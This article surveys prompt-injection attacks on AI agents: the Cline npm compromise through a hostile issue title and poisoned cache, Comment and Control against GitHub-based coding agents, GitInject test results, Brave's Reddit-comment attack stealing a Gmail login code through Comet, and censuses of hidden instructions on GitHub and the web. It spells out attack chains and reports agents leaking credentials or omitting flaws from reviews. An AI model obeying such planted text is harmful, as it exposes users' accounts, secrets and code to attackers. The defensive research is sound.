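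Cline says that OpenClaw poses no security risk, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rates the overall impact as low. Likhith considers it dangerous to install OpenClaw without asking the user, because it can run commands, read the whole disk and keep running after the user removes Cline. OpenClaw isn't malware, but people who don't know they have it can't restrict or update it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out that the attacker could as easily have installed a program that steals passwords.

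Cline audited its releases and found no tampered version of its editor extension. Khan had worried most about the extension because Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

### Who took the token?

Khan demonstrated only the start of the chain. He opened issues in his own copy of Cline's repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt. He did not tamper with Cline's real cache or take its credentials. For those steps he relied on Cline's public workflow files and his earlier research, in which he used the same cache technique to show flaws in other projects.

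Somebody else apparently tried the attack on Cline's real repository. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Michael Bargury (2026) reports finding a deleted issue, number 8904, in a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it in Cline's repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. The title contained instructions for the sorter that closely resembled those in Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test repository had been public until recently, and Bargury infers that the attacker found the method there.

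A second trace is that Cline's nightly release job failed several times between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognized the failures as a side effect of his own cache-poisoning tool, which anyone can download.

Accounts differ on how much this proves. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, and Bargury attributes the theft to the account behind issue 8904 with high confidence. SafeDep says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker took the token. SafeDep's wording is safer because neither Khan nor Bargury has a record of the npm token leaving the nightly job, or of the same person using it three weeks later. The issue is evidence of an attempt, and the failures suggest a tampered cache. The path Khan described is still the most likely explanation, because the nightly job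 held the token and the other evidence fits.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. The same account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The payload did no direct damage, but the attacker still put software on strangers' machines without their permission.

The date of issue 8904 also matters to whether Khan should have published. An attacker seems to have known about the flaw already, which weakens the usual objection that publishing an unfixed flaw teaches attackers. Publication got the workflows removed within half an hour, after private reports had achieved nothing in 39 days. If Bargury is right, testing the attack in a public repository was the more harmful mistake.

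### Comment and Control

Other companies' agents had much the same weakness. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent read hostile text in a pull request or issue, collected credentials from its runner and exposed them through GitHub.

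The first two attacks started automatically. The Copilot attack required a developer to assign the issue to the agent, but the hostile text was in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display to people. Guan got past three extra defenses that GitHub had given Copilot: a filter that removed credentials from the agent's environment, a scan of its output for secrets, and a firewall.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid small bounties, with $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 in the same month it paid the bounty. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then called it a known architectural limitation.

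Anthropic's fix only blocked one command, and Google's only added warnings to its agent's instructions. Guan objected that both agents still had far more tools than their jobs required. He expected his attack on Claude to work again with new wording, but he did not try a full bypass after the fix.

None of the companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of software flaws. Security scanners rely on CVEs to warn people about vulnerable versions, so someone who had pinned an old version of one of these agents, normally a sensible precaution, might never learn of the problem.

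Anthropic and Google had both changed their products, which left some users with the older behavior and no notice of it. So even if prompt injection comes from how models work, a vendor's argument that there is no faulty version to list would be weak here.

Several related flaws have since received public records:

- Google published an advisory on 24 April about how Gemini CLI decides which folders and tools to trust, with the maximum severity of 10, according to OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026). The CVE followed two months later. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) explains that a hostile configuration file could run code on the host before the sandbox started. Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action fix it.
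- In Claude Code, hostile text could cause the agent to request chosen files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so that the site's download counts carried private data out. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163, according to MITRE (2026).

Both are separate from what Guan reported. Each involved a flaw in a specific piece of software that a new version fixed, and the CVE system suits that kind of problem much better than it suits an agent with too many permissions.

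The wider problem persisted into August, when researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed that they could run code and steal credentials through Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). Customers could be exposed too, because the vendors shipped them similar default settings.

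### GitInject: testing attacks on GitHub itself

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that uses real GitHub workflows to test which agents resist which attacks, something individual demonstrations don't show. For each run, the software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, submits the hostile issue or pull request, waits for the agent to finish, checks what changed on GitHub and deletes the repository. For attacks meant to make a code review overlook something, a language model judges the review and the researchers check its verdict.

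The researchers tested 69 attack routes live on GitHub and compared the results with the predictions of three existing simulators. Fourteen routes worked. The best simulator missed ten of them and the other two missed all 14, partly because a simulated runner lacks details such as the file where GitHub's standard checkout step leaves a token.

The main experiment covered 11 attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and the five runs always gave the same result on GitHub.

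Results depended heavily on where the hostile text was. Coding agents look in a repository for a file of project instructions, such as CLAUDE.md, and treat it as coming from the owner. When a stranger's pull request adds or changes that file, the workflow may load the stranger's version before the agent starts its review. The table counts successful attacks, excluding one that only increases the owner's bill.

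| Model | Text in an issue or pull request description | Text in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

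In one of the file attacks, Claude read instructions stating that another team reviewed comparison operators in security code. It then failed to report a weakness it had reported without the file.

The zeros are weak evidence that the attacks don't work, because an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate of up to 43%. For Gemini, the researchers also changed the workflow's trigger so that outsiders' pull requests could reach secrets. Google's documentation includes a security warning about this option.

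GitInject seems to contradict Khan's result. It included an issue sorter much like Cline's, open to every GitHub user and with unrestricted tools, and all three Claude models resisted its attacks in every run. But those attacks tried to obtain a token or a list of private repositories, whereas Khan's issue title contained an instruction to install a helper package. That looks like ordinary work, so a model that refuses to reveal a token may still install a package that steals it. Khan also used a different model, Opus 4.5.

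### Which configuration changes helped?

The researchers then tested several defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and measured how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still complete.

| Change to the workflow | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token on the runner's disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
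| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| These three together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four together | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk is the obvious first step, since it takes one line and had no downside in the test. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the first three changes together for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' code. Two attacks remain. One persuades the reviewer not to report a flaw, and the other makes the agent do long, useless work that costs about $1.11 per pull request.

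The author filter gets its perfect score because it stops the agent from reviewing strangers' code. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. Removing Markdown files may also become less effective because agents increasingly accept instructions and tools in other formats, which the researchers did not test.

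### Would separate jobs have saved Cline?

Guan blames the attacks on the agent reading strangers' text on the same machine that holds powerful tools and secrets. The natural remedy is to split the work between one job that reads the text but has no valuable credentials and another that does the privileged work without reading the text.

By that description, Cline already ran the sorter and the nightly release in separate workflows, and only the release workflow had the publishing credentials. The separation failed because the release job trusted files that the sorter could write. So the rule has to cover storage as well, and a privileged job must not load anything that the reading job could have altered unless something checks it first.

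Even this stricter rule would not stop the first step of the attack on Cline. A stranger's issue title would still enter the prompt and could still mislead Claude into running the attacker's commands. The attacker would find little on the runner, mainly the sorter's Anthropic key, which they could use at Cline's expense. Removing the shell would prevent both the commands and the theft of the key, and sorting issues hardly requires a shell. Cline has since removed the sorter and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only with no shell.

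The rule would have stopped the attack at the third link. If the release job had downloaded its packages fresh each night, the altered files in the cache would have had no effect. Khan recommended this, accepting that releases would take a few minutes longer. Cline has since removed caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

Khan suggested separating the credentials further by publishing nightly versions under their own package name and publisher. An attacker with a stolen nightly token could then have reached only people who had chosen test versions. Cline instead stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now publishes only through a system in which GitHub vouches for the release workflow, so there is no stored npm token to steal. Cline's earlier releases had already used this system, according to Likhith, but the old token still worked. The new arrangement also depends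 on the clean cache, because an attacker's code running inside the release job could publish from there.

Arranging the jobs differently would not have corrected the deletion of the wrong token. Cline now tests whether the credential itself has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

Separate jobs usually have to pass data to each other, and that data can carry the attack. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, distinguishes hostile text that reaches an agent's prompt from hostile influence that passes through the agent's output into a later script. If the sorter can return only "bug", "feature" or "question", and a second job applies that label, an attacker can cause nothing worse than a wrong label. But if the second job inserts a free-text summary into a command, the attacker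 may be able to run code in that job.

Limiting an agent to a short list of permitted answers gives much less protection when one of the answers is "approve". In GitInject, removing the agent's permission to merge stopped none of the four attacks on its judgment, and the reviews still failed to mention the flaw. If a maintainer or a second job merges the code because of such a review, the attack succeeds, no matter how well the project has separated its credentials.

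## A Reddit comment that took over a browser assistant

The agents in the GitHub attacks started with only the access their tokens and workflows gave them. An assistant built into a browser can often reach every site where its user is logged in, which may include email, a bank and an employer's systems. In August 2025, two employees of Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed how one Reddit comment could take control of the assistant in Comet, the Perplexity browser that Amazon later sued over.

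### From a summary to a stolen login code

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the attack on a user who is logged in to Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity:

1. The user opens a Reddit post. One comment is behind a spoiler tag, which hides the text from people until they click on it.
2. The user clicks the button for a summary of the page. Comet sends part of the page to its model, including the hidden comment, without distinguishing the page's words from the user's.
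3. The model treats the comment as a request. The assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
4. The assistant starts a new login with that address, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
5. The assistant opens Gmail and reads the code.
6. The assistant posts the address and the code on Reddit, in a reply to the hostile comment.

The attacker can then take over the user's Perplexity account, even though the user did nothing after asking for the summary. The browser met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft because it read strangers' text on Reddit, had access to private data in Gmail, and could send that data out in a Reddit reply.

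The researchers gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack was possible. Many sites besides Perplexity send login codes and password resets by email, so anyone who controls an assistant that can read the inbox may get into accounts where the user wasn't logged in. Hiding passwords from the model would not have stopped the attack, because it never needed one.

### Why site separation did not help

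Browsers keep sites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define a page's origin by three parts of its address:

origin = (scheme, host name, port)

The scheme is usually http or https, and the port is a number normally left out of the address. A script on one page can read another page's data only if the two pages have the same scheme, host name and port. Reddit and Gmail have different host names, so a script on a Reddit page can't read the user's inbox, even though the same browser is logged in to both.

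The policy restricts scripts, but it leaves a user free to read a code in Gmail and paste it into Reddit. Comet's assistant did the same thing on the user's behalf. It opened pages, read them and typed, while the browser sent each site its usual session cookie. Gmail received an ordinary request from its logged-in user, with nothing to indicate where the code would go next. The code passed between the sites through the model's working text, which the policy doesn't cover.

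Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their main test, the user has the agent handle private details on one simulated site, then gives it a task on another, such as commenting on a Reddit post that contains planted instructions. On the simulated Reddit pages, Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the private details into the page in 18 of 30 runs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser did so in 20 of 30. This attack is easier than Brave's because the details were already in the conversation and the user had asked the agent to write something.

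Data can also pass from one site to another without an attacker. Wang and colleagues placed one site inside a frame on another site's page and asked for a summary of the whole page to be written in a text box on that page. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, included the framed site's private data every time.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) used a similar frame to steal data through Atlas's agent mode. They tested seven browser assistants in early 2026 and found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the preconditions for such a theft, if an injection succeeded. In those browsers, the separation between sites depends on the agent's resistance to injection. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection, so the study is better evidence that separation between sites is missing than of how easily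 an attacker could fool Atlas.

### One platform's cookie or all of them

A command-line tool that holds one platform's cookie can access less than a browser assistant can. If a hostile post on X hijacks an agent that uses twitter-cli, the attacker can misuse the user's X account, but twitter-cli has no command for opening Gmail. Brave's attack needed three sites, so it would have failed against an agent with only this kind of tool.

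But an agent that uses Agent Reach also has a shell, which gives it access to the user's files and other software. Browser assistants often lack that access. For example, Atlas's agent could not run code in the browser, download files or open other applications, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. So a browser assistant mainly endangers the user's accounts, while a command-line agent also endangers the computer. A command-line agent that runs in a sandbox with the cookie of one secondary account is safer than either type of agent in its usual setup.

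### Was the flaw fixed?

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix on 27 July, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish, and on 13 August its final test suggested that the fix now worked. Brave published on 20 August. After further tests, Brave added that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack and said it had reported the problem again.

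Perplexity said that it had fixed the flaw and that no user data had been compromised. Perplexity and Brave may have meant different things by a fix, since Perplexity could have blocked the demonstrated attack while variations still worked. Brave reported no real victims, which is consistent with Perplexity's claim about user data, but outsiders can't easily check that claim because a hijacked assistant's requests look much like the user's own.

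Two months later Brave published more attacks. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib hid instructions in an image as text too faint for people to notice. When a user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, the assistant read the text and followed the instructions. In Fellou, another browser with an agent, asking the assistant to open a hostile page was enough to trigger an attack. Brave also found an injection in Opera Neon but delayed publishing it at Opera's request. The researchers called the problem systemic.

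Brave had a commercial reason to publicize its rivals' flaws, as it was developing its own browsing agent, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner's independent tests support its general finding. They rated Brave, Edge and Firefox as safer than the others, but with more limited assistants. Microsoft, which makes Edge, supported their work with gifts. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that the security firm LayerX later tricked all six AI browsing tools it tested into leaking data by presenting the request as a game, and that most of the vendors had not fixed this by the end of June.

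### Separating the request from the page

Brave proposed four defenses in its August post: separating the user's request from page text, checking the assistant's actions against the request, asking the user before sensitive steps, and keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Brave's researchers say in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of their recommendations in Atlas.

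Google and OpenAI both work on the first of these. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome uses spotlighting, which directs the model to prefer instructions from the user and the developer over anything on the page. Both companies also train their models against known attacks.

This is little trouble for the user, but it can't be complete. An assistant that fills in a form has to follow the form's directions, so the model must still judge which of a page's instructions belong to the task. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says it expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

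### Checking actions against the request

Summarizing a Reddit thread doesn't require opening Gmail, so a check on each action could have stopped the attack Brave demonstrated early on. In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic can block any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered page, so instructions planted in a comment can't reach it directly. Brave uses a second model in a similar way. OpenAI's current documentation describes narrower checks, including a model that screens for phishing before the user signs in to a site.

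The check is harder when the attack resembles the task. An automated attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in Atlas planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. Both tasks involve writing an email, so a checker would have to examine the message's content. A checker that has little information about the page may also block something the user wanted, and the assistant then has to plan again or hand the task back to the user.

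Google also limits which sites the agent can use. In its design, a gate that never receives untrusted page text decides which sites are relevant. It keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version, announced in December 2025, tracked only the second list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests on Chrome within two months of that announcement.

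Site limits would probably have kept the assistant out of Gmail while it summarized a Reddit thread, but some tasks need both sites. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find their headphone order in Gmail and then ask on Reddit whether that model has a known fault. The limits would have to allow both sites, so a planted comment could still get the assistant to include a login code from Gmail in its question.

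Wang and colleagues' own defense, SOPGuard, covers this case by having the browser ask the user before the agent writes one site's data to another. SOPGuard reduced violations to zero in their tests and added 2% to 6% to the running time. The security firm Trail of Bits also recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. However, the browser would also interrupt the harmless version of the headphones task, because the model number came from Gmail.

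### Asking the user

Google and OpenAI have both built their browser agents to ask the user before certain actions. Chrome's agent is meant to ask before it sends a message, submits a form or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on an OpenAI computer, asks by default before it visits a new site, and again before actions such as making a booking or payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

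A prompt for permission to post on Reddit would probably make a user suspicious if they had asked only for a summary. The prompt is less useful if they had asked for a reply, because, as with the Pacman pull request, only the text itself would reveal the attack.

Atlas went further with Watch Mode, which required the user to keep the tab active while the agent worked on a sensitive site. OpenAI lists this among its controls against injection. It's a sensible precaution for a bank transfer, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating the task. Google tells users that monitoring is the most important protection and that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including mistaken purchases.

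### Giving the agent its own logins

Atlas also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent started without the user's cookies. This would have defeated Brave's attack. The assistant could still have read the hostile comment, but it would have found no email address or inbox and had no Reddit account to post from. Users lose almost nothing by using this mode to summarize a public page.

The drawback is that some tasks need an account. OpenAI's security chief, in a statement quoted by Willison, recommended logged-in mode mainly for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". Willison worried that talk of layered defenses creates a false sense of security. Trusting a reputable site such as Reddit or Gmail isn't enough, because anyone can post a Reddit comment or email a Gmail address.

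OpenAI scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing agent into other products, according to the company's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The table compares the logins that agents can now use, based on documentation from Google, Brave, Anthropic and OpenAI, including *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

| Agent | Logins it can use |
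|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Every site where the user is signed in |
| ChatGPT through its Chrome extension | The user's existing Chrome sessions |
| ChatGPT's built-in browser | Its own, separate from Chrome |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Its own, kept on OpenAI's computer |
| Claude's built-in browser | Its own, plus any the user imports from another browser |
| Brave's AI browsing | Its own, in a separate profile |

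As of late 2026, OpenAI offers both separate browsers and an extension that uses the user's ordinary browser. Google's agent works in the user's signed-in browser by default, although users of its Gemini Spark assistant may get a remote browser. Users have to sign in again in a separate browser, and some sites that work normally at home may block a cloud browser.

The separation also weakens as the user adds logins. ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to sites at first, but Notebookcheck reports that it has been able to since 25 August. Each session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Claude's browser offers to import cookies site by site, but every site is selected by default. A user who accepts the whole list gives the agent nearly the same access that Comet's assistant had. Email is the first login to leave out, because an agent with access to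 it could use it to recover many other accounts.

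## Two censuses of hidden instructions, on GitHub and on the web

The attacks on GitHub's agents and on Comet show what a planted instruction can do, but not how often an agent will encounter one. Two studies from 2026 counted such instructions in real online content. Nakibly and Babo, in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 145 million items on GitHub, and Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses. Both studies found thousands of passages addressed to AI agents, very few of which were attempts to steal anything.

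### Finding text that only the agent reads

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a simple formatting language that GitHub converts into the page visitors see. Markdown can contain HTML comments, which browsers never display. Most agents receive the raw Markdown, so they also read comments that a maintainer viewing the page can't see.

Nakibly and Babo, who work at the security firm Radware, collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added roughly 48 million more items, including comments, dating back to August 2025, from a public archive of GitHub activity. They also searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and of 250,000 new ones.

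Keyword search failed to identify injections reliably. The researchers matched 3,721 phrases typical of injections against one month of GitHub posts. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that screens for injections. Programmers often write about prompt injection, and a real attacker can avoid the listed phrases by using other words or another language.

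The researchers therefore looked for hidden text instead of specific wording. Their program extracted every HTML comment from issues, pull requests and comments. Two AI models and then human reviewers judged the results.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, ignoring routine markers from known software | 4,902,477 |
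| Flagged by a fast AI model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger AI model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers as addressed to AI | 2,281 |

The template step removed 60% of what the models had kept. A project can supply a form for new issues, with hidden guidance for whoever fills it in, and GitHub copies the form into every issue. Without this step, the study would have attributed the projects' guidance to thousands of people who had only filled in the forms.

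Human review mattered most for attacks. The stronger model had labeled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed only 32. They found 11 more among items the model had put in another category. The reviewers could not recover anything the models had already discarded.

The census also leaves out visible instructions, so the counts are minimums. It would have missed the issue title that probably led to the tampered Cline release, because GitHub displays titles.

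### Four uses of hidden text

| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A request that Copilot review the code in Japanese |
| Defense | 345 | 15% | A notice telling agents to leave one section to a human |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | An order to reveal the agent's credentials |

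Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, whoever wrote it. They don't count fake attacks that owners plant to test their own agents, or harmless probes clearly labeled as tests.

Most of the defensive text sets rules for agents. Of the 313 defensive findings from June to September, 56% were instructions to leave part of a pull request to a person, and about 32% were requests that agents identify themselves. Only 4% were traps, such as a request that any automated agent add robot emojis to the title. Three projects accounted for 69% of the defensive findings, so hidden defenses are far from widespread.

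About 40% of the steering text set the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer. Another 11% was briefs that people wrote for an AI and deliberately hid from human reviewers. One pull request for pandas-stubs, a Python project, contained a complete hidden implementation plan. The intent was harmless, but a human reviewer who doesn't open the raw text can't tell what the agent was asked to do.

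READMEs contained much less. Of the two million popular repositories, 107 had hidden text for AI, including four with attacks. Those four shared two payloads: an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a token called BETA, and an instruction for coding agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user. The researchers found no attacks in the 250,000 new repositories.

### The 43 attacks

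Nineteen of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests tried to steal the agent's secrets. In July 2026, for example, somebody opened what looked like a bug report about API keys in the repository for Google's Gemini CLI. In a hidden comment, they addressed the agent that looks for duplicate issues, named one of its real tools, and told the agent to copy the workflow's access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might publish it.

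Sixteen attacks tried to make the agent do something beyond its assigned task. Eleven of them came from one account, which posted the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on it to first star all of the account's repositories and follow the account. A subtler attack involved a game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot's owner has a coding agent build the features that players request, and one player's request included an instruction to secretly award that player a million points and hide the award during review.

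The remaining eight tried to dictate the agent's verdict. A hidden note in an issue filed with Microsoft's Agent Framework project said the issue had already passed review and told the issue sorter to output the values that would let it through.

The attackers chose their targets with some care. Twenty-four attacks were aimed at a particular kind of agent run by the project: 17 at issue sorters, five at CI agents and two at code reviewers. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the project's workflow file.

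Some of these people may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, and several of the targeted projects offer bounties. The attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack. Nakibly and Babo count these cases as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. That choice seems right from the project's point of view.

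On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Eight had disappeared, seven of them bait issues that their own author had removed. Only one attacked project had deleted the item. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but closing leaves the text in place for any agent that later searches old issues.

### What one in 3.3 million means for one project

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million. An agent that reads 10,000 items chosen at random can expect to meet

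10,000 ÷ 3,300,000 ≈ 0.003 attacks

which is roughly a one in 330 chance of meeting any. But a project's agent reads that project's items, not a random selection from GitHub. Imagine 330 projects with 10,000 items each, and one attacker who picks one of them. The average is still 0.003 attacks per project, although 329 projects face none and the remaining one is certain to be attacked.

Attacks were far more common than average in the Gemini CLI repository. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence. The census found an attack in item 21,573 in March and three more by item 28,901 in August. That is three attacks in at most 7,328 new items, or about one in 2,400. At that rate, an agent that reads 10,000 items would encounter about four attacks, more than a thousand times the average.

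This rate comes from a project picked because attackers kept returning to it, so it can't be used to forecast the rate for others. Still, a well-known project that publicly runs an AI issue sorter is more like Gemini CLI than like the average repository.

### Markers that anyone can type

The researchers had not expected the largest category, coordination. Agents working on the same project need a way to avoid doing the same task twice. In a project called aidevops, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden comment with its name and the time. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the earliest claim wins. Other projects use hidden markers to record how far a task has progressed or to hand it to another agent. An AI model reads the marker in 986 of the 1,519 findings, and a script or other agent software reads it in the rest.

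This practice accounts for almost all of the growth that Nakibly and Babo measured. Hidden texts for AI rose from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Coordination alone rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, and the number of projects doing it from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, including the 11 bait issues, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. Four months is a short period, and five projects produced more than half of the coordination markers across the whole study, so a few heavy users could change the rate considerably.

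A marker is ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one. GitHub records the author of each comment separately, so a script can check who wrote the marker. If the script doesn't check, a stranger could claim tasks to stop the project's agents from working on them, or mark their own change as approved. The study found 47 markers, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check.

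So far, the researchers have only inferred the risk of forgery from the design. They did not examine whether the programs that read these markers check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The fake note to Microsoft's issue sorter came closest, but its author had made up the format. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to accept markers only from their own bots and trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible label or status that only maintainers can set.

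### Replaying the attacks on five models

To test whether the 43 attacks could work, the researchers gave each one to five models, which played the kind of agent that the attack addressed. The models could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were simulated and nothing ran. Each model answered once with the full text and once with the HTML comments removed. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the planted action with the full text but not with the comments removed.

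Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never complied, and neither did GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight attacks (19%), one of them only partly. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The most vulnerable model tested is the kind a project is likely to use for sorting issues, because a job that runs on every new issue suits a small, fast model.

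The zeros call for some caution, because a model that resists 43 attacks could still fail on about 8% of similar ones. Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs with the full text, and Sonnet in 16. Returning no answer protects the secrets but leaves the issue unsorted, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the project.

Luna had also done the first screening in the census. For that job it had instructions to treat the hidden text strictly as data, but an attack that fooled it anyway could have gone uncounted.

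The replay was offline and each model gave a single response, so it tested only the first step of each attack. A real project's agent would have different instructions and perhaps other defenses. The attacks were also fixed and didn't adapt to each model. The 19% shows that some of the posted attacks could work, but it isn't an estimate of how often they would.

Removing the HTML comments stopped every attack that had succeeded, and GitHub already does this for its Copilot cloud agent. But removing them also deletes the other 98% of hidden text for AI, including the markers that projects rely on. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, which removes outsiders' hidden text but keeps what the project's members and bots wrote.

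That works for a project's own agent, but to a visitor's agent the project's owner is also an outsider. Thirteen of the 43 attacks, including all the bait issues, came from the repository owner's account, and a filter that trusts owners would let them through. An attacker can also defeat either filter with a visible instruction that looks like part of a normal report.

### Who hides instructions on the web

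Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 instances of planted instructions. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387.

Only the Common Crawl figure can be used to estimate how common such instructions are, because the other searches returned only pages that already matched a phrase. The estimate is about 10 per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 per million with roughly 13 on the web, a figure that uses all 15,387. The comparison is loose in any case, because the web study could miss unusual wording and other languages, and the GitHub study ignored visible text. Keywords worked better on the web, where 43% of the Common Crawl matches were real.

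Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people whose material a site hosts, such as employers posting job ads. Users commenting on forums, blogs and social media wrote 220, or 1.8%. Across all three sources, the users' share was 1.4%.

So the typical planted instruction on the web is a site owner's message to scrapers. The most common one tells the AI to return random numbers. The researchers sorted all 15,387 by purpose, allowing some to count more than once:

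| Purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or corrupting the AI's output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Improving somebody's reputation | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

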